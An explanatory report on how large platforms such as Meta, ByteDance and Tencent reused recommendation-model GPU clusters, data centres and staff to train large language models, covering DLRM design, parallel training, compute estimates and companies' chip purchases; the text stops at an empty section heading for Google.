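# Repurposing recommendation-system compute clusters for training frontier AI models

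## Recommendation models, language models and the clusters that train them

Several large internet platforms have trained language models with chips, data centres and engineering experience that they first acquired to choose which posts, videos and advertisements each user sees. The best documented case is Meta, the company behind Facebook and Instagram. In a history of its infrastructure, Meta writes that it built its first AI clusters, of about 4,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), to train ranking and recommendation models. It says it began training language models at scale in 2022 and later emptied five working data centres to make room for a single cluster of 129,000 GPUs.

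A recommendation model predicts which post, video or ad a user will respond to, and the platform uses those predictions to rank what it shows. A large language model (LLM) predicts text, and one that does this well can also write, answer questions and act as an agent that carries out tasks with software. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Recommendation models and LLMs both run on GPUs, which are chips that perform many simple calculations in parallel, or on similar special-purpose chips. "Compute" can mean the processing capacity of these chips or the amount of calculation done with them.

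Recommendation models used a lot of compute well before the rush to language models. *Software-Hardware Co-design for Fast and Scalable Training of Deep Learning Recommendation Models* (Mudigere, Hao and colleagues, 2021) described them as the largest single AI application in Meta's data centres by infrastructure demand. At Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, recommendation made up more than 70% of training jobs in the company's cluster, according to *DLRover-RM* (2023). That figure counts jobs regardless of size, so recommendation's share of Ant's compute could have been higher or lower.

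### From upload to ranking

When someone uploads a short video about repairing bicycles, the platform gives it an identifier and records facts such as its length, its language and the account that posted it. Length is a quantity, but the identifier, language and account are categories. Categories have no natural place on a number line, so the difference between video numbers 7,000,000 and 7,000,001 doesn't measure anything. Recommendation models handle categories with embedding tables, which are very large lookup tables that hold a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) for each user, item or feature. Training adjusts the vectors until those of similar videos are close together, so the bicycle video's vector should end up near those of other repair videos.

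When a user later opens the app, the system scores a list of candidate videos. *Deep Learning Recommendation Model for Personalization and Recommendation Systems* (Naumov, Mudigere and colleagues, 2019) describes the classic design for this step, known as DLRM. The model first looks up vectors in tables. In a table with one row for each video, the video's identifier selects the matching row. A feature with several values, such as the last fifty videos the user liked, selects several rows, which the model adds into one vector. Quantities such as the video's length pass through a small neural network that turns them into a vector of the same size. The model then takes the dot product of every pair of vectors, multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. Two vectors that point in the same direction give a large product, so a user and a video that suit each other produce a strong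 signal.

A second neural network takes these products, together with the processed quantities, and a last function squeezes its output into a number between 0 and 1:

p = σ(MLP(x, w₁·w₂, w₁·w₃, …, w₁·x, …))

Here x is the vector made from the quantities, the w's are the vectors from the embedding tables, MLP (multilayer perceptron) is the second network, σ is the squeezing function, and p is the predicted probability of some event, typically a click. If p is 0.12 for the bicycle video and 0.05 for a dance clip, the bicycle video goes higher in the feed. One model may predict several events at once, such as a click, a like and a comment (Park, Naumov and colleagues, 2018, *Deep Learning Inference in Facebook Data Centers*). A platform that cares about viewing time can have the last layer estimate seconds watched instead.

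A DLRM therefore has two kinds of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The entries of the embedding tables are called sparse parameters because each example uses only a few rows, while the weights of the ordinary neural-network layers are called dense parameters because every example uses all of them.

Training sets a model's parameters, and inference runs the finished model for users. In recommendation, users supply the right answers. The system records whether the person clicked, compares that with p, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Mudigere and colleagues distinguished offline training from online training. Offline training fits a candidate model to a large store of past data, as fast as the machines allow. Once the model is in service, online training continually updates it with the data it has just served, which needs fewer machines. Inference has to be quick,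 and Park and colleagues reported that Facebook's models usually had to score all the candidates for a user within hundreds of milliseconds. In 2026, Meta still described a conflict between model complexity, response time and cost for its much larger ads models.

### How thousands of chips train one language model

To train a language model, engineers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that follows in the text and computes the gradient, which describes how a small change in each parameter would alter the error. It then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error and moves on to the next batch of text.

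One chip doesn't have enough memory to train a large language model. The largest model in Llama 3, the family of language models Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, but each of the Nvidia H100 GPUs Meta used has 80 gigabytes of memory. Training a model this large requires a cluster, a group of chips joined by a fast network so that they can work on one job.

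According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 H100s and divided the work in several ways at once. Tensor parallelism split individual weight matrices into eight pieces, one for each GPU in a server. Pipeline parallelism split the model's 126 layers into 16 stages, which process successive batches like stations on an assembly line. Each copy of the model therefore used 128 GPUs (8 × 16). Data parallelism ran 128 copies side by side on different text, for a total of 16,384 GPUs. When Meta later trained on texts of 131,072 tokens, it also divided each text among 16 groups of GPUs, a method called context parallelism, and reduced the number of copies to eight.

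After every step the copies combine their gradients so that they all make the same update. To save memory, Meta also sharded this stage, so each GPU kept only a slice of the gradients and of the optimizer's running statistics, and the GPUs exchanged slices as needed. Because the whole cluster works in lockstep, one slow or broken GPU holds up the others.

### Counting operations

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second, measures speed. NVIDIA puts the peak speed of an H100 at 989 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers and about twice that for less precise 8-bit numbers.

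No training run reaches the peak, because chips also wait for data from memory and from one another. Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic. The Llama 3 run achieved an MFU of 38 to 43%. The total for any run follows by multiplication: chips × peak speed × MFU × seconds. For one day of the Llama 3 run at 41%, this gives

16,384 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s) × 0.41 × 86,400 s ≈ 5.7 × 10²³ FLOP.

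Meta's training budget for the 405-billion-parameter model was 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take about 66 days at this pace. Meta's model card, which appears on Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page, lists 30.84 million GPU-hours for the same model, equal to 78 days on 16,384 chips. The extra 12 days probably reflect restarts after failures and other time when chips were assigned to the job but made no progress on it.

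The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include the same multiplication as one way for a developer to estimate training compute. The other method is based on the model's design. For an ordinary dense large language model, training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. Such estimates have legal weight where a law sets a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a duty applies or is presumed to apply. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (Erben, Negele and colleagues, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2025). The Llama 3 cluster would have exceeded that amount in under three weeks.

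Analysts who compare companies' computing power often convert different chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak speed. An Nvidia A100, the older chip that Mudigere and colleagues used, peaks at 312 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, so it counts as about 0.32 of an H100. The conversion ignores memory and networking, which matter a great deal for recommendation.

Classic recommendation models used very little of a chip's peak speed. Mudigere and colleagues trained one production model on 128 A100s at an effective 766 trillion FLOP/s, between 2% and 4% of the chips' peak, depending on the number format. Their count may leave out the backward pass, which computes gradients. If so, the true share could be about three times higher, which would still be far below Llama 3's.

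The gap has since narrowed from both sides. Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026) reports an MFU of 20 to 25% for the company's main ads model, which borrows much of its structure from language models. A language-model run in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) had an MFU of 21% when running steadily and 18% including the slow periods after restarts. Utilization alone would therefore be poor evidence for workload classification, the task of inferring from measurements what kind of job a set of chips is running.

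### What each workload demands of a machine

Classic recommendation models have low utilization because most of their parameters are in embedding tables, which require many memory fetches and little arithmetic. Park and colleagues reported that a typical Facebook model in 2018 had more than 10 billion parameters in embedding tables and 1 to 10 million in dense layers. They also measured arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs for each number it fetches from memory. It was 20 to 200 for dense layers and only one or two for embedding lookups. During a lookup, a fast arithmetic unit is mostly idle because nearly all the time is spent fetching rows from scattered places in memory.

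The embedding tables later grew much larger. *Two-dimensional Sparse Parallelism for Large Scale Deep Learning Recommendation Model Training* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2025) cites a Meta ads model with up to 3.2 trillion parameters, about eight times as many as the largest Llama 3 model. Over 98% of the ads model's parameters are in embedding tables, which take up more than five terabytes.

However, a model's parameter count is a poor guide to how much arithmetic its training requires. The largest of the three production models that Mudigere and colleagues described had 12 trillion parameters but needed only 5 million FLOP per training example, because each example used so few rows. A model with 793 billion parameters but far more computation in its dense layers needed 638 million. By the Commission's formula, Llama 3, with 405 billion parameters, needed about 2.4 trillion FLOP per token, well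 over a thousand times what the 793-billion-parameter model needed for a whole example.

Recommendation training makes up some of the difference by reading far more data than language-model training does. Mudigere and colleagues described training runs that use tens of petabytes. The scaling law in the Llama 3 paper, which matches model size to compute, gave a training set of about 16.5 trillion tokens, or very roughly 65 terabytes of text.

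The chips also talk to each other differently. No single GPU can hold the embedding tables, so engineers split them across all the GPUs in the job, while every GPU keeps its own copy of the small dense layers. Each GPU receives its own batch of examples, and most of the rows it needs sit on other GPUs. *RecD* (2022), a paper on the training pipeline for these models, lays out what happens in each step:

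1. The GPUs exchange identifiers, so that each one learns which of its rows the others need. Engineers call this pattern, in which every chip sends something different to every other chip, an all-to-all exchange.
2. Each GPU looks up the rows it holds and adds together those that belong to one feature.
3. A second all-to-all exchange carries the resulting vectors back to the GPUs that asked for them.
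4. Each GPU runs the dense layers on its own examples and computes the error.
5. On the way back, the GPUs combine their gradients for the dense layers in an operation called an all-reduce. Another all-to-all exchange sends the embedding updates to the GPUs that own the rows.

The forward exchanges slow training because GPUs must wait for them. Mudigere and colleagues noted that a GPU can combine dense gradients while it computes something else, but it cannot start on the feature interactions until the embedding vectors arrive. Engineers cannot sort the rows in advance so that each GPU has what it needs, because each new batch of users and videos needs different rows. When Mudigere and colleagues went from 8 GPUs to 128, a model with thousands of tables achieved only about half of the ideal speed-up.

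Communication delays got worse in larger jobs. In the ads model that Zhang and colleagues examined, the time for computing embeddings rose from 100 to 200 milliseconds as they added GPUs, but the all-to-all exchange took more than 600 milliseconds at about 1,000 GPUs. They divided the GPUs into groups, each with a full set of embedding tables, and synchronized the groups afterwards. Training speed then rose almost in proportion to the number of GPUs, up to about 4,000.

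Language-model training also moves a great deal of data, but in a regular pattern that engineers can plan around. Every step needs the same weights in the same order, so a GPU can fetch the next slice while still computing with the current one. Meta kept tensor parallelism, which needs the fastest links, inside single servers and used the slower connections between servers for data parallelism, which tolerates delay better.

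The workloads also differed in the number and size of their training jobs. Meta's *Training large language models at scale* (2024) describes a shift from training a very large number of models on comparatively few GPUs each (typically 128, as late as 2022) to running fewer and far larger jobs for generative AI. Outside Meta, *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) covers 711 hours of a single language-model training run on 6,144 GPUs, or about 4.4 million GPU-hours.

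| | Classic recommendation model | Classic language model |
|---|---|---|
| Where the parameters are | Almost all in embedding tables | Almost all in dense layers |
| Arithmetic | 5 to 638 million FLOP per example | About 2.4 trillion FLOP per token (Llama 3, 405 billion parameters) |
| What usually limits speed | Memory bandwidth and all-to-all exchange | Arithmetic, and keeping thousands of chips in step |
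| Main traffic between chips | Embedding vectors, from every chip to every other | Combined gradients and slices of the weights |
| Typical use of a cluster | Many modest jobs | A few very large jobs |

The table describes the two workloads as they were when platforms began training language models at large scale. Recommendation models have changed a lot since then.

### Three meanings of repurposing

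A platform can repurpose its recommendation compute for language models in three ways. It can move existing GPUs from training ranking models to training language models. It can use surplus chips that it ordered for recommendation, which may never run a ranking job. Or it can buy new chips for language models and run them with the sites, networks, software and staff it already has for its recommendation business.

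Meta has reused data centres and software to train language models, and very probably GPUs as well. It built its 4,000-GPU clusters for ranking. When language-model work took off, it scaled its training jobs from 128 GPUs to 4,000 within a few weeks, which left hardly any time to build new clusters, so the jobs very probably ran on the existing ones. For its later 129,000-GPU cluster, Meta installed new H100s in five data centres it had emptied. Tectonic, Meta's distributed file system, streamed training data to recommendation models in 2021 and provided the storage for Llama 3 three years later.

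The later sections treat these meanings separately because they affect recommendation differently and leave different evidence. Moving a GPU to a language model takes it away from ranking, at least for a time, but doesn't change the company's total chip count. Using a surplus chip takes nothing from the ranking models already running. Installing new chips in an old building raises the count, but whatever used to run there has to move elsewhere.

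## Why Meta ordered more GPUs than its recommendation systems needed

Between 2021 and 2023, Meta went from having too few GPUs for its recommendation models to having enough to train large language models as well. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, has said that a GPU shortage kept Meta from improving its short-video service as quickly as it wanted, so he ordered the GPUs it needed and then doubled the order in case another large service came along. He didn't know that the other service would be a language model. Reuters, reporting from inside the company, described a less orderly process in which Meta had bet on the wrong chips and had to redesign its data centres.

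### How short video created the shortage

For years, Facebook and Instagram mostly ranked posts from people and pages that a user already followed. TikTok, ByteDance's short-video app, drew on videos from all its users. Meta responded by launching Reels, its own short-video format, and showing more "unconnected content", its name for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. In an April 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Mark Zuckerberg*), Zuckerberg said this increased the number of items Meta could show one person from thousands to hundreds of millions.

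A rough calculation shows that a wider pool of videos takes far longer to rank. Suppose that scoring one video for one user takes 200 million FLOP, well below the 638 million per training example that one of Meta's 2021 models needed. An Nvidia A100 running at its peak speed could score 2,000 videos in just over a millisecond, but it would need more than three minutes to score 300 million, and users expect a feed in under a second.

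Platforms handle this in stages. A small model that needs little computation cuts the hundreds of millions down to perhaps a few thousand, and a large model ranks those. Both models learn from what people watched, and they have more to learn than before because a stranger's video, unlike a friend's post, comes without evidence that the user cares about the person who posted it. On an earnings call in February 2023, Zuckerberg attributed much of the recent improvement in recommendations to larger models that needed more computation. He said Meta had moved its models from central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in ordinary servers, towards GPUs.

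Meta (2022) told investors that watch time in Facebook's Reels player rose 15% after the company launched a new large recommendation model. Zuckerberg had already named Reels first among seven investment priorities for 2022, in remarks that the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) later posted online.

By the middle of that year, Meta's infrastructure team was pushing for five times as many GPUs by year-end, chief product officer Chris Cox told staff in a memo. The memo, which appears in The Daily Star's *Read Meta’s internal memo warning employees of ‘serious times’ ahead*, lists this goal under Reels and the "discovery engine", Meta's name for its recommendation system. Fortune (2022) also reported that Meta could not put the content people wanted in their feeds without far more GPUs.

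### The overhaul of 2022

Meta started from a weak position. Until 2022 it ran most of its AI work on CPUs, according to an April 2023 Reuters article based on an internal memo and interviews with 12 people who knew about the changes.

That seems to conflict with Mudigere and colleagues' training of Meta's recommendation models on A100s in 2021, but the two accounts probably describe different parts of the business. GPU clusters trained some of the largest models, while CPUs handled smaller models and much of the inference, which happens every time someone opens an app. CPUs also suited models that consisted mostly of embedding tables, but that advantage shrank as the dense layers grew. In *Meta’s Bizarre AI Infrastructure Choice Costs Them $100s of Millions*, the chip analysts Dylan Patel and Gerald Wong (2023) argued that Meta had relied too heavily on CPUs even for its smaller recommendation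 models, because GPUs were much cheaper over their lifetime.

Meta had also designed its own inference chip. Two of Reuters' sources said that by 2021, combining CPUs with the custom chips was slower and less efficient than a system built around GPUs, and that the custom chip could run fewer kinds of model. Meta had planned to deploy the chip widely in 2022, but it cancelled the rollout and ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs that year instead.

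Only one anonymous source told Reuters about the size of the orders, and Meta declined to comment on them, but the company's accounts are consistent with a purchase on that scale. Reuters estimated from Meta's disclosures that the overhaul added about $4 billion a quarter to capital spending, which nearly doubled from its 2021 level.

In the spring of 2022 Meta named two new heads of engineering, and more than a dozen executives left during the reorganisation. At the end of the summer Zuckerberg and his senior staff spent five hours reviewing the company's computing capacity. Santosh Janardhan, the new head of infrastructure, wrote in a memo dated 20 September that Meta had a significant gap in its tools and processes for developing AI, and that closing it would require fundamental changes to its buildings and software.

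The data centers would take the longest. GPUs training the same model have to be close together on a fast network, and they use more power and give off more heat than CPUs. Janardhan and four of Reuters' sources said the facilities needed 24 to 32 times as much networking capacity and liquid cooling, so Meta had to redesign them entirely. Meta paused or cancelled planned construction in four locations.

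In February 2023, Meta reported $4.2 billion in restructuring costs for the previous quarter, covering data-centre write-downs, offices and other cuts. It lowered its forecast of 2023 capital spending from $34–37 billion to $30–33 billion by spending less on construction, but still planned to add a lot of AI capacity. On Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2022 Follow Up Call* (2023), Susan Li, the chief financial officer, said the new data-centre design would fit more equipment into each rack and work for both AI and ordinary computing.

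Data Center Dynamics reported that Li said in April the new buildings wouldn't come online for a few years, so they couldn't ease the immediate shortage. Meta therefore had to fit most of its incoming GPUs into data centres it had designed for other equipment.

### Zuckerberg's memory and Reuters' reporting

Zuckerberg and Reuters' sources agree that Meta was behind and needed more computing capacity to compete with TikTok. In the Patel interview, Zuckerberg said the decision to order extra GPUs "came from being behind", and that most of his decisions that later look good came from not wanting to repeat a mistake.

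Zuckerberg and Reuters explain the shortage differently. On Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2023 Results Conference Call* (2024), Zuckerberg said that Meta had under-built its GPU clusters for Reels. He didn't mention the company's reliance on CPUs or its cancelled chip. Reuters attributed the shortage to those two choices but did not report that Meta had deliberately ordered a surplus.

When Meta cancelled its own inference chip, it had to buy other hardware to do the same work. Some of the GPUs that count as a reserve in Zuckerberg's account may therefore have been replacements for the cancelled chip.

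Zuckerberg had already described a reserve on 26 April 2023, the day after the Reuters article appeared. According to Meta's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2023), he said that "a couple of years ago" he had asked his infrastructure teams to plan enough capacity for existing products plus a buffer for major new ones. He also said that Meta was no longer behind on AI infrastructure. That would date his request to about 2021, when Meta still planned to deploy its own chip. But Li said in February 2023 that the AI build-out had really begun in 2022. They could both be right if Zuckerberg asked for spare capacity in 2021 and Meta placed large Nvidia orders only after it cancelled the chip.

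In February 2024 he said he had wanted room for Reels and for one more AI service of the same size. Two months later he told Patel that he had doubled what Meta needed for Reels, feeds and content ranking combined, which would be a larger reserve. He did not say how many chips the reserve contained on any of these occasions.

All three descriptions date from after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and spare GPUs began to look very valuable, so hindsight may have made the plan seem more definite than it was. Cox linked the extra GPUs to recommendations in a memo he wrote before ChatGPT's release, but he might have done so whether or not Zuckerberg had asked for a reserve. The evidence for the doubling is therefore mostly Zuckerberg's own word. His recollection that the spending was controversial is easy to believe, since Meta's revenue fell for the first time in 2022 and the company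 laid off about 11,000 people that autumn.

Zuckerberg's account is more credible because he doesn't claim to have foreseen the language-model boom. When Patel asked whether he had known the reserve would be for AI, he said he had expected something that involved training large models, probably to do with content. That description would also have fitted another recommendation service.

### What the GPUs were doing in early 2023

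In February 2023, Reuters quoted Li as saying that "basically all of our AI capacity is going towards ads, feeds and Reels". Meta released LLaMA, its first widely used language model, the same month. Both can be true because training an important model can take a small share of a large company's chips for a few weeks. Li may also have excluded research machines from her count.

Her other statements support this, though less precisely. In the February follow-up call she said that substantially all of Meta's capital spending supported its "Family of Apps", which includes Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and that this was also the main use of its AI investment. That could include language models, since a chatbot inside WhatsApp would count as part of the Family of Apps. In April she said more specifically that most AI investment was still for recommending posts and ranking ads.

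Meta therefore did not have a large stock of idle GPUs available for language models at the start of 2023. Either much of the reserve had not arrived, or the recommendation teams were already using it. The teams had good reason to use it, since Zuckerberg told investors that month that he expected even larger recommendation models to bring significant further gains.

Meta's priorities were already changing. Four of Reuters' sources said the company made generative AI products a priority only after ChatGPT's release, although a Meta spokesperson said several teams had been working on them for more than a year. Zuckerberg announced a new generative AI team in February. In April, Meta kept its capital spending forecast at $30–33 billion, but the forecast now covered increased investment in generative AI as well as capacity for ads, Feed and Reels. Li said that if spending rose further in the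 near future, she expected generative AI to be the main reason.

### Whether the surplus made Llama possible

Meta did not need surplus GPUs to train the first LLaMA. Touvron and colleagues at Meta trained the largest version, with 65 billion parameters, on 2,048 A100s in about 21 days. They very probably used the Research SuperCluster, which Meta had announced in January 2022 for its researchers, separate from the clusters behind its products. They also trained Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, on the Research SuperCluster and on production clusters, both of which used A100s.

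The table below estimates how long one of Meta's ranking clusters, with about 4,000 GPUs, would have needed to train each model if all its GPUs were A100s. It converts H100 time to A100 time by peak speed and assumes equal utilization.

| Model | Reported training time | Time on 4,000 A100s |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 65 billion parameters | About 1 million A100-hours | About 11 days |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | About 1.7 million A100-hours | About 18 days |
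| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 30.84 million H100-hours | About 1,000 days |

Meta could have trained the first two models by borrowing a single ranking cluster for a few weeks or by renting chips. In May 2022 Microsoft announced that Meta would use a dedicated cluster of 5,400 A100s in Microsoft's cloud for AI research, more than twice as many GPUs as Touvron and colleagues used for the largest LLaMA.

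Llama 3 depended on large numbers of H100s. Patel's question suggested that Meta began acquiring them in 2022, and Zuckerberg neither confirmed nor corrected the date. Nvidia announced the H100 in March 2022 and the first systems shipped that October, so the GPUs Meta added during most of 2022 must have been older models, mainly A100s. Meta received H100s in large numbers only later. In May 2023 Patel and Wong expected it to buy more of them that year than any other company, including Microsoft. Llama 3 was in training by 1 February 2024.

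It isn't clear how many of those H100s came from the doubled order. Meta could have ordered some in 2022, when it was still thinking mainly about Reels, and others in 2023, when it was openly spending on generative AI. Neither Zuckerberg nor Li has distinguished between them. It is therefore plausible that the reserve made Llama 3 possible, but the public record doesn't establish this, and the claim is very probably wrong for the earlier Llama models.

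Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, less than 5% of the 350,000 that Zuckerberg expected it to own by the end of 2024. Even if Meta had skipped the extra order and bought half as many, it could have done this run by giving language models priority over recommendations. That would have hurt ads and Reels, which made money at a time when Llama did not.

The cost of the chips was a smaller obstacle. At around $30,000 each, a common estimate at the time, 16,384 H100s would cost about half a billion dollars, while Meta's planned capital spending for 2023 was at least $30 billion. The network and the building would add to the cost, but Meta could still afford the project.

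After ChatGPT's release, every large AI developer wanted H100s, and buyers in 2023 often waited many months for delivery. If Meta had placed its first large order that year, it would probably have had to delay Llama 3, rent GPUs from a competitor or take more of them from its recommendation teams. Ordering early reduced the need for these measures, whatever Zuckerberg originally intended the extra chips for.

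## How other platforms' recommendation compute fed their language models

Meta's executives have explained, with some gaps, why they bought so many GPUs, but other platforms have said less. ByteDance, Tencent and Google all run very large recommendation systems and train their own language models, while X, formerly Twitter, has a sister company, xAI, that trains them. Most public information covers total spending and priorities, and rarely shows specific chips being moved from ranking to language models.

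### ByteDance

ByteDance runs TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin, and trains the language models behind the chatbot Doubao. Its ranking systems must use a lot of chips, but ByteDance is private and doesn't hold public earnings calls, so most figures for its chip holdings come from press reports.

TechNode's *ByteDance orders more than $1 billion in GPUs from Nvidia* (2023) reported that by June 2023 ByteDance had ordered more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia GPUs that year for cloud services and AI. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance Has Gobbled Up $1 Billion of Nvidia GPUs for AI* (2023) reported around 100,000 chips, a mix of A100s and H800s. The H800 was Nvidia's version of the H100 for China, with slower links between chips. The two figures imply about $10,000 a chip, which is low for an H800, so either most of the chips were A100s or one of the figures is wrong.

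Tom's Hardware also dated the A100 orders to before August 2022, when the US government told Nvidia to stop selling its best chips to China. ChatGPT came out three months later, so ByteDance probably didn't buy those A100s mainly for a chatbot. It could have wanted them for short video, its cloud business or both.

ByteDance was soon training language models on a cluster of similar chips. In *MegaScale* (2024), engineers from ByteDance and Peking University described training a model with 175 billion parameters on 12,288 GPUs. They reached an MFU of 55.2%, which was 1.34 times what they got from Megatron-LM, Nvidia's open-source training software. The GPUs belonged to the same generation as the A100. At the A100's peak speed, the cluster's useful output was

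12,288 × (3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s) × 0.552 ≈ 2.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

OpenAI trained GPT-3, which also had 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens. By the European Commission's formula, that took about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which the ByteDance cluster could have done in about 41 hours. The cluster's peak speed matched that of about 3,900 H100s, less than a quarter of the number used to train Llama 3. If ByteDance really had some 100,000 GPUs, it could have set aside these 12,288 without taking much from TikTok and Douyin.

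Later papers describe more GPUs and more ambitious training jobs. *ByteScale* (2025) covers training on more than 12,000 GPUs with texts of up to about two million tokens. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a system for detecting and recovering from failures, which the company had deployed on a platform of more than 200,000 GPUs and used in a three-month language-model run on 9,600 of them. ByteDance was still developing training systems in May 2026, when its engineers published *MegaScale-Omni* (2026), on training models that handle several kinds of media. These papers are good evidence that ByteDance had the chips and skills to run large language-model jobs, but they don't settle whether TikTok's ranking teams had used the same machines earlier.

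ByteDance then built up a much larger stock of chips, though they were not well suited to frontier training. The Chinese business outlet Caijing claimed that ByteDance had stockpiled about 100 billion yuan ($13.7 billion) worth of chips, as Chen relayed in *Tencent, Alibaba buy Nvidia GPUs from ByteDance stockpile, report says*. They included Nvidia's H20, which the US barred from export to China in April 2025. At a commonly estimated price of roughly $12,000 each, that sum would buy more than a million H20s, so it probably includes whole servers or orders that Nvidia had not yet delivered.

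The H20 peaks at 148 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, about 15% of an H100's peak, but its memory is about a fifth faster than the H100's. This makes the H20 weak for training large language models but quite good at tasks limited by memory, such as embedding lookups and running trained models. A platform with many H20s can therefore use them more for ranking and chatbots, and less for training, than its total spending might suggest.

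ByteDance has had reason to look abroad for compute to train frontier models. According to Tom's Hardware's *ByteDance plans to sidestep U.S. sanctions by renting Nvidia GPUs*, The Information reported that the company planned to spend more than $20 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, including up to $7 billion on access to GPUs in other countries. ByteDance denied the report. Renting GPUs would add language-model capacity without drawing on the recommendation fleet.

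Chinese regulators have reportedly forbidden ByteDance to use Nvidia chips in new data centres in China. *Bytedance Reportedly Tops Chinese Nvidia Chip Buyers* (Gill, 2025) attributed this to The Information, which also reported that the company had a large inventory of chips it couldn't use. If the rule works as described, ByteDance can install Nvidia chips in China only in existing buildings, many of which it presumably built for its video apps. That would make its older sites there more valuable to its language-model teams.

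ByteDance expected to spend around $14 billion on Nvidia chips for 2026, according to a South China Morning Post report summarized in BTW Media's *ByteDance ramps up Nvidia chip spending amid AI surge*. BTW Media attributed the demand to both generative AI and recommendation algorithms but did not divide the sum between them. ByteDance's language models very likely benefited from the sites, staff and purchasing power of its video business. It is plausible that ByteDance also moved GPUs from ranking to language models, but the evidence is circumstantial.

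### Tencent

Tencent owns WeChat (Weixin in China), which has more than 1.4 billion monthly users. It also sells advertising, publishes games and develops the Hunyuan language models. Because Tencent is publicly listed, analysts can ask its executives every quarter which of these businesses get its GPUs, and the executives have changed their answers over time.

On Tencent's *TCEHY Q4 2024 Earnings Call* (2025), chief strategy officer James Mitchell said the company was spending on GPUs for four uses. The most immediate was advertising technology and, to a lesser extent, games, where he said the returns were high. The others were training language models, renting GPUs to cloud customers, and running AI products for consumers. Mitchell said the industry had stopped believing that each new generation of language model needed ten times as many GPUs, and he credited the change to DeepSeek, a Chinese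 developer that had trained a strong model with relatively few chips.

Two months later the US had restricted the H20, and an analyst asked how Tencent would cope. Martin Lau, the president, said on Tencent's *TCEHY Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) that the company had a strong stockpile of chips. He said they would go first to advertising and content recommendation, which brought immediate returns, and then to training language models. Lau thought smaller training clusters could give very good results, so he expected Tencent's existing high-end chips to last for a few more generations of models. Caixin Global's *Tencent Pushes Forward on AI Despite US Chip Curbs* (2025) also reported that Tencent was using stockpiled chips for advertising and gaming.

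The clearest evidence in 2025 of a shared pool of chips came from Tencent, which had bought them in anticipation of export controls. In contrast to Meta's story, Tencent's executives put recommendation first, language models second and cloud customers last. In November 2025, Lau told analysts that Tencent put internal use ahead of renting out AI chips when they were scarce, Sun reported in *Tencent Says It Has Sufficient GPUs for HunYuan Model Despite Chip Shortage*.

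Tencent's order of priorities changed in 2026. The company rebuilt its language-model team and training software, released a preview of Hunyuan 3 in April, and began work on a larger successor. On Tencent's *TCEHY Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Mitchell said GPUs for advertising raise revenue quickly, and he treated GPUs for Hunyuan as a longer-term investment. In August, he said the immediate primary use of the company's capital spending was to train bigger Hunyuan models, according to Tencent's *Q2 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Lau said Tencent would build the model first, then build applications, and then rent out the remaining compute. He said Tencent could already have sold, at a profit of more than 30%, some of the compute it had ordered a few months earlier.

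These statements don't amount to a clear reversal, because in 2025 Lau was dividing an existing stockpile of chips, while in 2026 he and Mitchell were mostly talking about new purchases. Lau also told analysts to think of capital spending as two parts, one for the established businesses and one for the new AI business. Advertising could therefore have kept every chip it already had. Tencent also greatly enlarged its ad recommendation model during the same quarter, so there is no sign that Hunyuan grew by taking compute from it.

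Tencent spent 18 billion yuan in 2025 on its Hunyuan models and its chatbot, Yuanbao, excluding AI work for its existing products (Tencent, 2026). It planned to more than double its spending on new AI products in 2026 and to pay for it from the earnings of its core businesses. Based on the two sets of profit figures it publishes, the new products reduced its operating profit by about 19 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. These sums include far more than chips, so they can't be used to work out what share of Tencent's GPUs went to these products.

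The language-model team also did not get all the computing resources it wanted. A Hunyuan researcher told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that Yao Shunyu, who led the team, had repeatedly pressed executives for more, according to KrASIA's *Tencent’s Hunyuan may shift toward world models after leadership change*. This is one anonymous account, but Yao would have had little reason to do so if the models had their own separate and sufficient supply.

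In November 2026 the US announced new limits on remote access to advanced chips through data centres outside China. Tencent told analysts that training the next generation of Hunyuan would take longer as a result, according to HK01's *騰訊業績會｜AI算力受限拖延模型研發 資本開支料28年始回落* (2026). Mitchell expected the cloud business to be much less affected because it could run its main AI services on Chinese chips. Tencent had by then allocated more compute to model services and GPU rental, according to The Business Times' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand* (2026). Its capital spending that quarter was 81.4 billion yuan, more than in all of 2025. The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026) reported that Tencent made large advance payments for compute for purposes including Hunyuan, its office assistant and AI features across its products.

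Tencent's executives have confirmed that they weigh recommendation against language models when they assign GPUs, and few other companies have been as open about this. The executives have disclosed their priorities but not chip counts, and they have not described taking GPUs away from advertising.

### Google

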